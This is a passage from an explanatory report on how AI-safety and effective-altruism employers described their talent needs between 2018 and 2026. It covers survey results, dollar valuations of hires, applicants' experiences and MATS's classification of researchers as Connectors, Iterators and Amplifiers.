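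Junior roles generally had broader requirements and needed much more of a manager's time. Greg argued that there would never be enough of these roles for all the good candidates, because even someone who trained junior staff full-time could not manage dozens at once. An employer might still gain a great deal from hiring an excellent candidate instead of a very good one. But a 23-year-old management consultant who heard only that the movement needed good people might give up a promising career and then keep applying for jobs without being hired.

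Greg wanted employers to describe exactly what kind of person they would hire in unlimited numbers, and to publish the number of applicants per place for all other roles. 80,000 Hours took up the second idea in an article that November. When it posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought such ratios might discourage people who had little chance from betting too much on these jobs. Another doubted that the ratios would help, because a Walmart in Washington had accepted about 2.6% of its applicants, and this was little evidence that its jobs required rare abilities. This reader added that knowing the typical applicant had less than a year of experience would not help candidates if the best ten applicants all had fifteen years.

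### A year of applications

In February 2019, a German medical graduate writing under a pseudonym described the applicants' side in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The writer had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. After 20 applications in a year, all for work on the long-term future, movement building or grantmaking, the writer had received no offer.

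The writer listed the time spent on each application. Applying to the research scholars' programme at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours and ended after a second work test. Applying to be a philosopher's chief of staff took 32 hours, including a two-day trial. The 20 applications took 298 hours in total, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work. The writer guessed that searching for jobs and deciding where to apply would double that. Employers paid for some of the time in four cases.

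The count of 20 makes the record look slightly worse than it was. The writer dropped out of three processes, applied twice to organisations that had not advertised a post, and reached the last stage for about five jobs. Several employers probably considered the writer capable of the work, which would make the writer the kind of person the critics had said existed.

Hearing about the shortage made the rejections harder to take. The writer summed up their apparent message: "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The writer acknowledged that nobody had actually said this. But *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* (2019), a reply to the account, agreed that talk of talent gaps had led the writer to expect that a generally capable person would find a job fairly easily.

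Other applicants replied with their own records. One had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on the same research scholars' programme after spending 30 hours on that application. This person could afford the search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Time-consuming tests therefore favoured people with savings or family support, which is one reason Open Philanthropy paid candidates for its remote tests.

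These accounts come from people who chose to share them, but figures from employers point the same way. *Is EA bottlenecked* (2020), a job-seeker's collection of the evidence, describes Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round for research analysts. Hundreds of people with strong résumés applied, 17 were offered a three-month trial, and five got jobs. The Effective Altruism Foundation in Germany received 66 applications in two weeks and made two offers. These figures can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done well, but they make it hard to believe that employers lacked plausible applicants for junior research posts.

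Discouraging people could also deter good candidates. 80,000 Hours had met people who almost didn't apply because they thought they had no chance, but then got the job. It advised readers to apply to find out whether they were suited to the work, and to apply elsewhere too. *The career and the community* (2019) described a longer route, in which someone spends a couple of years testing a career in an institution such as the World Bank and, if that and other fields don't work out, brings the expertise back to the movement's own organisations.

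### Did the movement already have the skills?

Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey of the movement's members gave a rough check on supply. Respondents reported the fields in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study, and Rethink Priorities compared their answers with the skills leaders had asked for in their own survey that year. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 462 (38%) had experience in at least one of the skills leaders most wanted.

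| Experience of three years or more | Members |
|---|---|
| Management | 214 |
| Operations | 131 |
| Government and policy | 118 |
| Machine learning | 103 |
| Generalist research | 76 |
| Technical AI safety | 13 |

A second group of 607 members, some of whom were also among the 462, had applied to or planned to work at an effective-altruism organisation but had never worked at one. 80,000 Hours estimated that such organisations had 20 to 40 openings a year. Even if every opening had gone to someone in this group, hiring them all would have taken at least 15 years.

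The comparison is looser than these numbers suggest. Three years as a manager in another field may not prepare someone to run an AI safety team, and some of the 462 already worked at effective-altruism organisations, while others didn't want to. Rethink Priorities warned that one survey measured how many members had a skill and the other measured how many leaders thought it important. At most, one could compare the order of the two lists. Software engineering was the most common skill among members but was not among the skills leaders most wanted.

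Still, the bottom row of the table supports the leaders' view. Only 13 respondents were experienced in technical AI safety, so a shortage there is easy to believe. For managers and operations staff, it is more likely that employers could not find, test or take on the people who existed, or wanted something that three years of experience did not guarantee. 80,000 Hours' surveys had counted both groups as "talent" the movement lacked.

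### From talent gaps to named skills

In the 2018 article, 80,000 Hours wrote that it did not have "very much confidence" in the answers about past hires and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. But it also wrote that the results suggested "huge value" in finding out whether one was suited to these jobs, which a reader could reasonably have taken as a reason to apply.

The staff member who wrote the question defended it in the comments on 80,000 Hours' October post. The staff member argued that leaders know how they feel about a colleague today, but if asked what they had expected before hiring that person, they might answer with what they had learned since. Future hires seemed even harder to value, because nobody knows how a search will turn out. But the staff member now thought the framing "was probably a mistake", because the values of past and future hires differed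 much more than most readers realised.

A month later, on 12 November 2018, 80,000 Hours published a longer clarification and accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It argued that fields are rarely short of talent in general, and that naming the skill and the problem is nearly always clearer. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understood safety and, ideally, could define new lines of work, and operations staff able to run a nonprofit of fewer than 50 people. It also listed strategy researchers who could make sense of a field with no settled questions, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government posts. Jobs with narrower descriptions are harder to fill, so a "talent gap" might be evidence that most talented people could not help close it.

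The same article explained why a shortage does not make a job easy to get. If employers typically accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will accept between 3% and 30% and still reject most people. Higher pay would not necessarily ease the shortage because, as one employer had said in 2017, existing staff would expect it too. If an employer gives ten equally paid staff a 10% raise in order to attract an eleventh, hiring that person costs about twice the old salary.

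80,000 Hours also gave a definition that it and others sometimes used, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. In a footnote to the clarification, 80,000 Hours noted a flaw in this definition. If one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would add the same value, the second organisation would seem more talent-constrained simply because community organisers have less money to give away.

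Perhaps the biggest concession was that employers had recently received so many good applicants for some positions that they could not tell the best ones apart. Those positions would have been hard to fill two years earlier. Part of the shortage the surveys described may have ended before readers acted on it.

80,000 Hours added notices to its older articles in April 2019, including the 2015 one that had popularised the term, warning that they might mislead anyone who had not read the clarification. It kept its underlying advice that people suited to the scarce roles should try for them before earning to give, with a backup plan in case they failed.

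In May, 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement for the question about past hires. In the new question, a genie offers an employer either a new applicant or a sum of money, which can go to any organisations or people the employer chooses. The applicant is as far ahead of the next best candidate as the employer's last hire had seemed to be when applying. 80,000 Hours hoped this wording would remove the advantage of having already trained someone and stop rich organisations from treating extra money as nearly worthless. It had not yet tested the question on anyone.

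## 2019 to 2024: leaders' meetings begin to ask about AI safety by itself

### The 2019 Leaders Forum

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders again around 1 July 2019, soon after 80,000 Hours had drafted its new money question, but the published results gave no monetary value for hires. Thirty-three of the 56 people who received the questionnaire answered, including six from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute. The only named employers devoted to AI were DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with one respondent each.

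CEA repeated the main question from 80,000 Hours' 2018 talent gaps survey, which asked respondents to choose up to six types of talent their own organisation needed and up to six the whole movement needed. CEA counted 351 picks across both lists, and Rethink Priorities later reported the most popular ones as percentages. The two sets of figures are consistent if 22 respondents thought the movement needed government and policy experts and 21 thought it needed managers. For their own organisations, 17 wanted generalist researchers, 16 wanted operations staff and 14 wanted managers. About 12 picked machine-learning and AI expertise for their own organisation, and about 12 picked it for the movement.

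Most of these results were close to those from 2018, but operations fell from first place to sixth, losing 16 picks after CEA adjusted for the size of the two samples. CEA thought the movement might be starting to fix its shortage of operations staff. But the number of leaders who wanted operations staff for their own organisations fell only from 20 to 16, while the number who thought the movement needed them fell from 21 to fewer than ten. Leaders seem to have believed that the shortage was ending mainly at other organisations, and CEA suspected that they were too optimistic about those organisations.

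The survey also addressed the previous year's argument over whether employers lacked people or the capacity to use them. CEA told respondents to rate their talent constraint as 1, the lowest score, if they could hire many outstanding candidates given enough money or the capacity to absorb them, so a shortage of supervisors did not count as a talent constraint. Average ratings barely changed from 2018. But when CEA invited respondents to describe other constraints, more than half of the 17 published comments were about management, mentoring or the difficulty of absorbing new people. One respondent said they could have hired more researchers if they had better supervision to offer. Another said that training people for new kinds of work held them back "much more than the availability of good candidates".

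These comments support the critics who had blamed organisational capacity, although hiring people who could manage others would still have helped. That may be why so many leaders picked management.

A reader pointed out another problem in the comments under Aaron Gertler's *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* (2019), CEA's report of the results. When asked what an organisation will "need more of", a leader could name the skills it needs most or the skills for which its need is growing fastest. For example, an organisation might always need managers badly and need policy experts a little more each year. The reader suggested asking separately about the level of need and the change in need, each on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings would also have shown the size of the gap between two skills in a respondent's top six.

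### Whose opinions were these?

CEA offered the results as a starting point for discussion and warned readers not to treat them as authoritative or as a consensus, even among leaders of effective-altruism organisations. One critic thought the warning was too weak. The critic estimated that about half the respondents worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that most came from groups concerned with the long-term future. Anti-poverty organisations were largely missing.

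Max Dalton, CEA's executive director, mostly agreed. Three staff members had voted on a list of possible guests, and Dalton expected that their networks had biased the result. Dalton wrote that it was probably a mistake to call the event the "Leaders Forum" and to present the answers in a way that encouraged readers to change their minds about the movement's priorities. It would have been more accurate to describe the respondents as some people CEA staff thought it would be useful to bring together for a few days.

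Another weakness, for anyone interested in AI safety, was that the sample leaned towards people who considered AI important, but hardly any of them ran an AI safety team. Their answers could show that they wanted more AI expertise in general, but not which experts a laboratory would have hired.

### An engineer's appeal

Over the next few years, information about what AI safety employers needed came largely from individual employers. In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, published an appeal called *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. Jones wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. As a rough test, Jones suggested that anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine-learning library should apply.

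This was more useful to a programmer than anything in the leaders' surveys, which had offered "machine learning and AI technical expertise" as a single option. A respondent who picked it might have wanted someone to invent new methods or someone to make large experiments run reliably. Jones specified which kind of person was needed, and worked alongside the people who would do the hiring.

But the appeal was weaker evidence about the field than a survey would have been. Anthropic trained large models, which takes a lot of engineering, while a group working on mathematical theory might have needed no engineers. Jones had spoken to other organisations, but readers could not tell how many, or whether any had disagreed. A company also gains from attracting more applicants than it can hire, and it loses little if some of them spend a year retraining and never get a job. Even a small survey lets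 readers see how many employers share a need and how many did not respond.

### 2023: nineteen AI safety experts

In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum wrote to 54 AI safety experts at employers such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 19 replied. Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the answers as quick personal opinions from experts whom experienced CEA staff knew well, not as the views of the experts' employers.

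The main question on talent was about outreach, not vacancies. Respondents said whether they wanted more or less effort to interest each of several groups in AI safety. Justen and colleagues asked them to assume that the outreach would be good and suited to the group, but to allow for how hard the group was to reach, and to choose "much more" for at most four groups.

Someone could therefore give a group a low rating because its members might not be much use to the field, others might already be reaching them, or they might be nearly impossible to recruit. A low rating for some kind of researcher did not mean employers had no jobs for such people.

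Information security experts, who protect computer systems and data from theft and attack, ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine-learning PhD students. Security had not been among the main results of the surveys of effective-altruism leaders, and Justen and colleagues did not report why respondents now put it first. Demand for it seems to have lasted, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still listed AI security in 2026 as an area that might need more people.

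Of the 19 respondents, eight did only technical work, eight did only governance work and three did both. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people develop and use AI. The two sides largely agreed:

| Rank | Governance respondents | Technical respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information security experts | Information security experts; promising machine-learning PhD students (tied) |
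| 2 | Current policymakers | – |
| 3 | Promising machine-learning PhD students; graduate policy students (tied) | Current policymakers; academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |

As one might expect, governance people were a little keener on policy students and technical people a little keener on academics. There were so few respondents on each side that one changed answer could have reordered the list, and Justen and colleagues thought there was a reasonable chance that the differences meant little. The two groups' agreement on machine-learning students is more interesting, because a governance researcher has no obvious professional reason to favour them.

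In their written answers, many respondents asked for seniority and for expertise that outsiders would recognise. They mentioned senior machine-learning researchers, policymakers with technical knowledge, and people with strong networks or communication skills. They also suggested outreach programs for more senior professionals. Justen and colleagues called these answers a brainstorm because respondents had not rated one another's suggestions.

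Respondents disagreed about how much time the field had. About eight thought it should pace itself because its chances to influence AI would remain good for five to ten years. Others thought the next few months would be decisive for policy, or the next year or two for the field as a whole. A promising PhD student may take years to become an independent researcher, while a security expert or a serving policymaker can be useful almost immediately. Respondents who expected the best opportunities to pass within a year therefore had little reason to make recruiting students a priority.

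### What governance employers wanted

The expert survey listed groups to reach but barely described the jobs they would do. Sam Clarke (2023) had begun to describe those jobs in June, in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, after interviewing a few people who hired for research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. Every team wanted people for "policy development", working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do.

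Clarke gave two reasons for the shortage. Demand had risen because opportunities to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent. Supply was limited because few people can both judge whether a policy would do more good than harm overall and understand an institution in enough detail to say what someone there should do about the policy. A finished proposal would specify the office that should act, the legal authority it should use, the regulation and its technical details, and a plan for what might go wrong.

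Beyond this shared need, employers wanted different people:

- GovAI wanted researchers who could develop and carry out an agenda with a high degree of autonomy. It also valued people who could write clear, lasting explanations of important ideas.
- Rethink Priorities wanted researchers on China, on American regulation, on the conduct of AI companies and on computing power. It had just hired a research manager, the lack of whom had been holding back its growth.
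- Think tanks wanted people who could turn a proposal into a plan for government and start putting it into practice, sometimes writing a memo at short notice.
- AI companies wanted policy developers too, along with people who could build agreement among colleagues so that the company actually adopted a policy.

Clarke's interviews help explain why leaders in 2018 wanted policy experts for the movement but seldom for their own organisations. Few of the employers surveyed that year worked on governance, whereas Clarke interviewed only employers that did. By 2023, several teams said they were interested in people with the right policy skills.

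Clarke also talked to two people about technical work for governance, such as testing models for extreme risks and improving security at AI companies. Organisations could contract out some of this work, but not when the job included working out what to ask. Clarke's example was the question of how good "decentralised" training (spread across many small computing sites instead of one large one) would become. An engineer can't answer that without first deciding what "good" would mean for a government trying to monitor AI development. Clarke thought people who could answer such questions were especially scarce. *AI governance and strategy*, another individual's account of gaps in the field, also listed a need for people with technical backgrounds, preferably in hardware, to support work on regulating computing power.

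Some interviewees said junior researchers tended to put too much effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which a new employee can pick up easily, and too little into learning facts about the world, such as how a legislature makes decisions or how governments have regulated cybersecurity. They also said some junior researchers could have improved quickly by practising their writing.

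Clarke cautioned that an employer's interest in a kind of person did not mean it would soon advertise for one, and that employers had not necessarily endorsed the detailed lists of skills, although the interviews had informed them. One reader asked how many people Clarke had interviewed, a number the post does not give. Another pointed out that someone highly qualified for policy work in Britain might be of little use in the United States, India or China. Others thought Clarke had overlooked jobs in government and international bodies, whose small AI teams could have a lot of influence. A reader who worked in policy thought too many researchers had never had an ordinary job, and mentioned an excellent policy researcher who had learned how large organisations behave by working in a warehouse.

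### 2024: skills for the whole movement

The survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum was again of the older, broader kind. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, David Moss and Willem Sleegers reported the answers of 25 attendees, whom the organisers had chosen with a focus on the movement's branding and funding. They also sent a shorter version to about 100 other organisations and received seven replies, though many of the emails had probably landed in junk folders.

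Attendees rated the value of recruiting for each skill "across the EA movement" on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored well. Many technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training scored lowest at 3.0. Attendees largely agreed about leadership, policy and operations, but disagreed considerably about most other skills.

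Critics of research-heavy training later cited this ranking, but it covered the whole movement, not just AI safety. On average, the same respondents wanted 27% of the movement's resources to go to AI, 16% to global health and 15% to farm animal welfare. Since all these causes need leaders but only some need machine-learning experts, a respondent could believe that AI safety needed such experts most and still give them a middling score for the movement as a whole.

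The mixture of causes may not fully explain this, though. *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) gives the answers of 59 people whom CEA surveyed at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. They picked up to three subfields that most deserved significantly more resources, and advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. So even people focused on existential risk did not make technical work their main priority for extra resources. But the question covered resources of every kind, and they may have passed over technical research because it already had more than other subfields. The report also describes broad agreement at the event that talent was the main constraint on AI safety, though the published questions did not ask about that directly.

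### Three prices for a hire

The 2024 survey brought back the dollar values, but replaced the old question about losing a past hire with three new ones.

| What respondents valued | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first-choice applicant instead of the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A person with the same potential as a typical hire joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

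The values for a single role were far below the averages of over $1 million and $7 million in earlier surveys. Rethink Priorities attributed this mainly to the change in the question. Money may also have become more useful to the respondents, so they asked for less. Eleven organisations at the forum estimated that together they could spend another $86 million over the next year before the extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as their current spending.

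The averages are higher than the typical answer. Individual answers to each question generally varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few very large values raise the average (the mean) far above the median (the middle answer). Suppose five employers value filling a junior role at $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The median is $60,000, but the mean is $244,000, which is more than four of the five employers would give.

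Rethink Priorities emphasised the mean because it reflects the total value of many hires. In the example, a funder who found one recruit for each employer would create $1.22 million of value, which is five times the mean. The median better reflects what a typical employer thinks, and the mean depends heavily on whether the person who answered $1 million was right. Neither figure is much use to an applicant with an offer from one of the five employers, who would do better to ask that employer, as a commenter named Vasco advised.

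### Which decision each price could inform

The difference in value between an employer's first and second choice matters most to someone deciding whether to take a job or earn money to donate. If that person turns down a junior offer, the employer usually hires the runner-up and loses only the difference between them, about $89,000 on average. A donation larger than that would leave the employer better off. The applicant's decision also depends on what the runner-up would do without the job, which the employer's answer leaves out. Employers can use the same figure to estimate how much it might be worth spending to identify the best applicant.

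Knowing the value of filling a role helps an employer decide whether to start a search, or whether to hire the runner-up if its favourite declines. Rethink Priorities compared the two answers from each respondent and found that a second-choice junior hire was worth about $190,000 more than an empty post on average, but only $95,000 more at the median. The median was close to the cost of employing someone, so hiring the second choice might often not be worthwhile.

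This conclusion depends on how respondents understood the question. If they took into account the salary an employer saves by leaving a post empty, $95,000 was what the runner-up would add after costs, and hiring that person would be well worthwhile. If they forgot about the saving, Rethink Priorities was right to compare the figure with the cost. The question also didn't specify how long the post would stay empty, so one respondent could have assumed a year and another as long as a typical employee stays. 80,000 Hours had found a similar flaw in its 2016 question.

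The value of a new person joining the movement matters to funders of outreach and training. Rethink Priorities calculated that a project would seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million if it brought in one person a year who was as good as a typical junior hire and would not have joined otherwise. A project with a 10% chance of doing so might justify $200,000. Rethink Priorities added that a funder might need to adjust these amounts for risk and for other uses of the money.

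Vasco thought these values were too high. On the published averages, a junior recruit to the movement is worth 23 times the advantage of a first-choice applicant over the runner-up, and a senior recruit 16 times. If a junior role lasts three years and a senior one ten, the recruits would have to work for about 69 and 161 years to produce that much value. (Vasco's own figure for juniors was 121 years, based on a lower value for a first-choice applicant.)

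Moss replied that the better comparison was with the value of filling a role at all. By that measure, a typical respondent thought a recruit was worth about five times as much to the movement as to the first employer. That could be about right for someone who goes on to several more jobs, does more valuable work in later ones, or contributes outside work. Vasco answered that, except for a few senior posts, employers who can't hire a particular candidate usually hire someone slightly less qualified rather than leave the role unfilled.

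If Vasco was right about that, a funder who used the $2 million figure would spend too much on recruitment. Moss's comparison works better when the job would otherwise stay vacant, or when the runner-up takes another useful job that nobody else would have filled. Rethink Priorities had not asked employers how often either happens.

Several respondents were wary of the numbers, and two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. One would have preferred a working group on the value of hires, or several versions of the same question to check whether people's answers were consistent. Moss agreed that such checks would help but thought they would lengthen a survey people already found too long. Moss added that different wordings had produced very high values for years, and that if those values were misleading, respondents were more likely to have given answers that sounded good than to have been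 confused.

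## 2024: MATS sorts researchers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, staff of the training program MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders, about the talent that technical AI safety teams needed. The interviews dealt only with this field and distinguished between kinds of researcher, whereas the 2024 forum survey had covered every cause in the effective altruism movement.

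As a training program, MATS had a practical reason to do its own study. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, explained that most people need years to learn to contribute to the field, while the program's research phase lasted ten weeks. MATS therefore relied heavily on selecting the right applicants, and preferred those who were already 90% of the way there. Its sixth round drew 1,221 applications, according to *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a set of slides by the program's co-director, Ryan Kidd.

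Early in the project, yams and colleagues found that the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders was only partly true. The claim implied that MATS should look for applicants with original ideas about what to study. But it applied mostly to mid-sized organisations with overstretched leaders, and even these often needed people skills more than new insights. Smaller groups had plenty of ideas to work on, because they had usually formed around a founder's vision or found senior advisers early.

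Yams and colleagues published a "distilled consensus" instead of individual answers. They gave no counts, so readers can't tell how many interviews support a statement about small organisations. They left out governance organisations because they weren't confident that they had enough data. They also concentrated on research that assumes dangerous AI will be built much like today's systems, since most of the jobs and money were in that area.

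### The three types

Connectors link theory to experiment by using an original account of how advanced AI might behave to decide which experiments are worth running. Most can also design and run those experiments. The report's examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, all established AI safety researchers.

Iterators make progress by running many experiments and learning quickly from each. The main example is Ethan Perez, who had contributed to a wide range of projects by prioritizing efficiently and wasting little time between tasks. The other examples are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. An experienced Iterator can predict how an experiment will turn out and already knows what to run when computers become free. Beginners may choose a project simply because they have heard it is useful. With practice they can develop research taste, the ability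 to choose promising questions and scope them without constant guidance.

Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers, organisers or communicators. They seldom come up with research ideas themselves. Kidd's slides list Bill Zito, Oliver Zhang, Emma Abele and Chris Akin as Amplifiers, though the 2024 report names no individuals of this type. According to yams and colleagues, Amplifiers make up most of the staff of field-building organisations, including MATS.

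On a team investigating whether AI models conceal what they know, a Connector might argue that a model hiding an answer must still represent it internally, and propose a way to look for it. An Iterator might test 30 variations of the method over a month and find that it fails on larger models. An Amplifier might notice that two colleagues are duplicating work, get the team more computing time and make sure somebody writes up the result.

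### Recognising and training them

Connectors are the hardest to recognise. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would identify them, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One suggested that MATS should interview every applicant who passed an initial screen, and expected interviews to be cheaper and more accurate than tests or written questions.

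Connectors are also slow to train. They need to read widely and then regularly argue about their ideas with various experts, who are busy and often work in places closed to outsiders. MATS gave no typical training time, but expected a long wait before a Connector produced useful work. Some never do. Newcomers can win respect with a complete account of how AI will lead to catastrophe, but such accounts are hard to get right and often can't be tested yet. If they become attached to the account without making it understandable to others, people reject it and the newcomers stop improving. Asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee told MATS that the ideas "would have to be really good".

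Iterators are easier to find because nearly all of them have already done well elsewhere, often as engineers. Yams and colleagues suggested that if two postdocs had spent equally long in academia, the one who had published substantially more papers of the same quality was the better Iterator. Similarly, they considered the faster of two people with equal scores on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, to be the stronger Iterator. These are rough signals at best, because one good paper can take ten times as much work as another, and someone who finishes short exercises quickly may still write code that colleagues struggle to build on.

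To become an Iterator, a technically able person needs a problem to work on and a community that can help. Even a beginner can be useful to a team with many experiments to run, though someone from another field may need six months or more of preparation. Only some Iterators go on to lead teams.

Management experience is one of the best signs of a good Amplifier. Amplifiers learn mainly by doing the job, and can pick up the necessary background from an introductory course on AI safety. Organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who knew little about the field. MATS thought that ordinary careers already taught people to manage and communicate, so special training might be unnecessary.

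Yet MATS also found that too few managers were coming from other fields or moving up from technical jobs. If the wider economy had plenty of suitable people, something other than ability was keeping them out. Perhaps they had never heard of the jobs, or employers were mainly considering people they knew. MATS suggested either recruiting more experienced professionals or teaching interpersonal skills to those already interested in AI safety. The better choice depends on which obstacle matters most, and the interviews don't show that.

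### What each kind of employer wanted

MATS summarised the interviews by saying which type each kind of organisation gave priority to.

| Where the work takes place | Higher priority | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
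| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators who knew machine learning well and could plan a series of experiments without stopping to write up each result. Nearly every role also required excellent programming, since a weaker developer could easily get lost in a company's very large codebase.

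A Connector had typically founded each group with fewer than ten staff to pursue their own idea. The founder wanted people to test that idea and had little use for a second Connector with a different one. These groups were generally short of money, and their founders could usually manage them without help. MATS did not explain why these groups preferred Iterators to machine-learning engineers. One plausible reason is that in a tiny team, the person who builds an experiment also has to decide what to try next.

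As organisations approached 20 staff, they began to badly need Amplifiers to manage people, projects and research. Several wanted a manager who also had a strong research vision, but found that people with strong visions tended to be worse at compromise. These organisations prioritised people skills because the job required cooperation and the existing leaders could supply the vision.

The row on independent researchers reflects the views of funders, who told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS inferred that funders would prefer Iterators. Academics, who are not in the table, also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies and small groups did. They like work that relates the transformer, the design behind current language models, to older ideas about artificial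 intelligence.

Part of the preference for Iterators may have been a preference for experience. The AI companies wanted experienced Iterators in particular, and most organisations would have made an exception for a Connector with a strong record of influential ideas. MATS saw many aspiring Connectors among its applicants and concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show that organisations would have preferred an accomplished Iterator to an accomplished Connector.

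Interviewees also disagreed about what they would need in future, so MATS presented its ranking as valid only for now. Demand began to shift as organisations grew and AI agents made the engineering easier, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a later Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd.

### Fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors

The table does not define what it means to prioritize one type over another. In the comments, yams and colleagues reported that a typical wish was for 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, which puts Iterators far ahead and Connectors last by number of people wanted.

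Ranking the types by value per person gives a different order. A manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and, by MATS's estimate, is responsible for about half of what the team produces. Suppose each Iterator on a managed team produces one unit of useful work a year. In a team of five, the manager gets credit for 2.5 of the five units, which leaves half a unit for each Iterator. In a team of ten, the manager gets credit for five units, and each Iterator still gets half a unit. A manager is therefore worth five to ten times as much as an Iterator, even though the employer wants five times as many Iterators as managers.

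Giving the manager half the credit is only a convention, because neither side would produce as much without the other. An employer deciding whom to hire next needs to know how much more work the organisation would do with one extra person, which depends on who already works there. In the invented organisations below, a manager can supervise up to five Iterators, and an Iterator with no manager produces nothing.

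| Current staff | Gain from one more Iterator | Gain from one more manager |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Iterators, 2 managers | 1 unit | None |
| 10 Iterators, 2 managers | None | None at first, 5 units after five more Iterators join |
| 15 Iterators, 2 managers | None | 5 units |

All three organisations might hope to add dozens of Iterators and several managers over the next few years. But only the one with eight Iterators would benefit from another now, and the one with fifteen should look for a manager. The one with ten should hire a manager only if it expects to find more Iterators. MATS attached the same condition to its estimate of a manager's value. Real Iterators can do some work without a manager, so the actual differences would be smaller.

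Connectors are harder to value. MATS guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability research than 30 Iterators. If so, the Amplifier and the Connector together are worth more than 25 additional Iterators. Even if the Amplifier is worth five Iterators, the top of MATS's range, the Connector must be worth more than 20. This calculation assumes that people's individual values can be added together, which is a big simplification, and MATS gave the original comparison as an opinion in a comment. But it shows that people who rank Connectors last by headcount could still think a good one extremely valuable.

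An aspiring Connector can be worth far less to an employer than a proven one. Suppose one aspiring Connector in 40 turns out to be worth 20 Iterators and the others contribute nothing. An untested one is then worth half an Iterator on average. Employers in this position would be right to ignore most applicants who want to set research agendas but still be very keen to hire the few who have already done it well.

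Headcounts are still useful to a training program, which has to decide how many people of each type to admit. To staff a new safety team at an existing organisation, MATS would have wanted to produce one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. It might need fewer Amplifiers in practice, because many organisations promote managers from their own staff. But someone choosing between research and management cares more about what one extra person would add and how many others could do the job.

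### Did the AI companies need managers more?

The commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, who wanted managers more than any other kind of hire, disputed the row on AI companies. In the hiring plans it published in April 2024, the team expected a shortage of management capacity to limit its growth. The manager role was hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, managed people and projects well, and was enthusiastic about its research.

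When yams and colleagues replied that the two claims were compatible, they were treating the table as a ranking by headcount. But they had defined the ranking as showing which type employers prioritized, and most readers would take that to mean which type to hire first. Read that way, the table was wrong about at least one important team.

The team's size may explain why. *Circuits Updates* (2024), from Anthropic, reports that the team had 17 people after hiring ten in 2023, and that it planned to grow substantially. MATS had found that independent organisations developed a strong need for managers at around 20 staff. A fast-growing team of 17 inside a large company could easily have the same need, which would make it more like those organisations than like a larger or more settled team at another AI company.

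MATS also predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if the shortage of managers became severe enough. Google DeepMind had already created separate roles for managing people and leading research. The shortage therefore depends partly on how much an employer asks one person to do.

The Anthropic commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. MATS answered that a research engineer was more or less an Iterator with somewhat different technical skills. This makes "Iterator" a very broad category, which includes both people who choose and interpret experiments and people who build the software that makes large experiments possible. Andy Jones's 2021 appeal for engineers was more specific about the kind of work Anthropic wanted programmers to do.

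### Who would ask for a Connector?

One reader compared asking employers how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The comparison fits small groups particularly well, because most of them already had a Connector in charge. The people who most needed a Connector may have been those who would have joined an organisation nobody had founded yet.

MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need, because that depended on the right overall strategy for AI safety, which it considered a complicated question. So the objection stands, and the report's low ranking of Connectors applies only to jobs at existing organisations.

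The funders' answers are more informative here, because funders can pay for work that no existing organisation is doing. They too preferred established directions to new agendas, which surprised the reader who had made the comparison. Someone with a speculative agenda would therefore have had trouble getting a grant in 2024. But funders can misjudge which research will matter, so their answers can't show that the existing agendas were good enough.

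### How many people can one agenda use?

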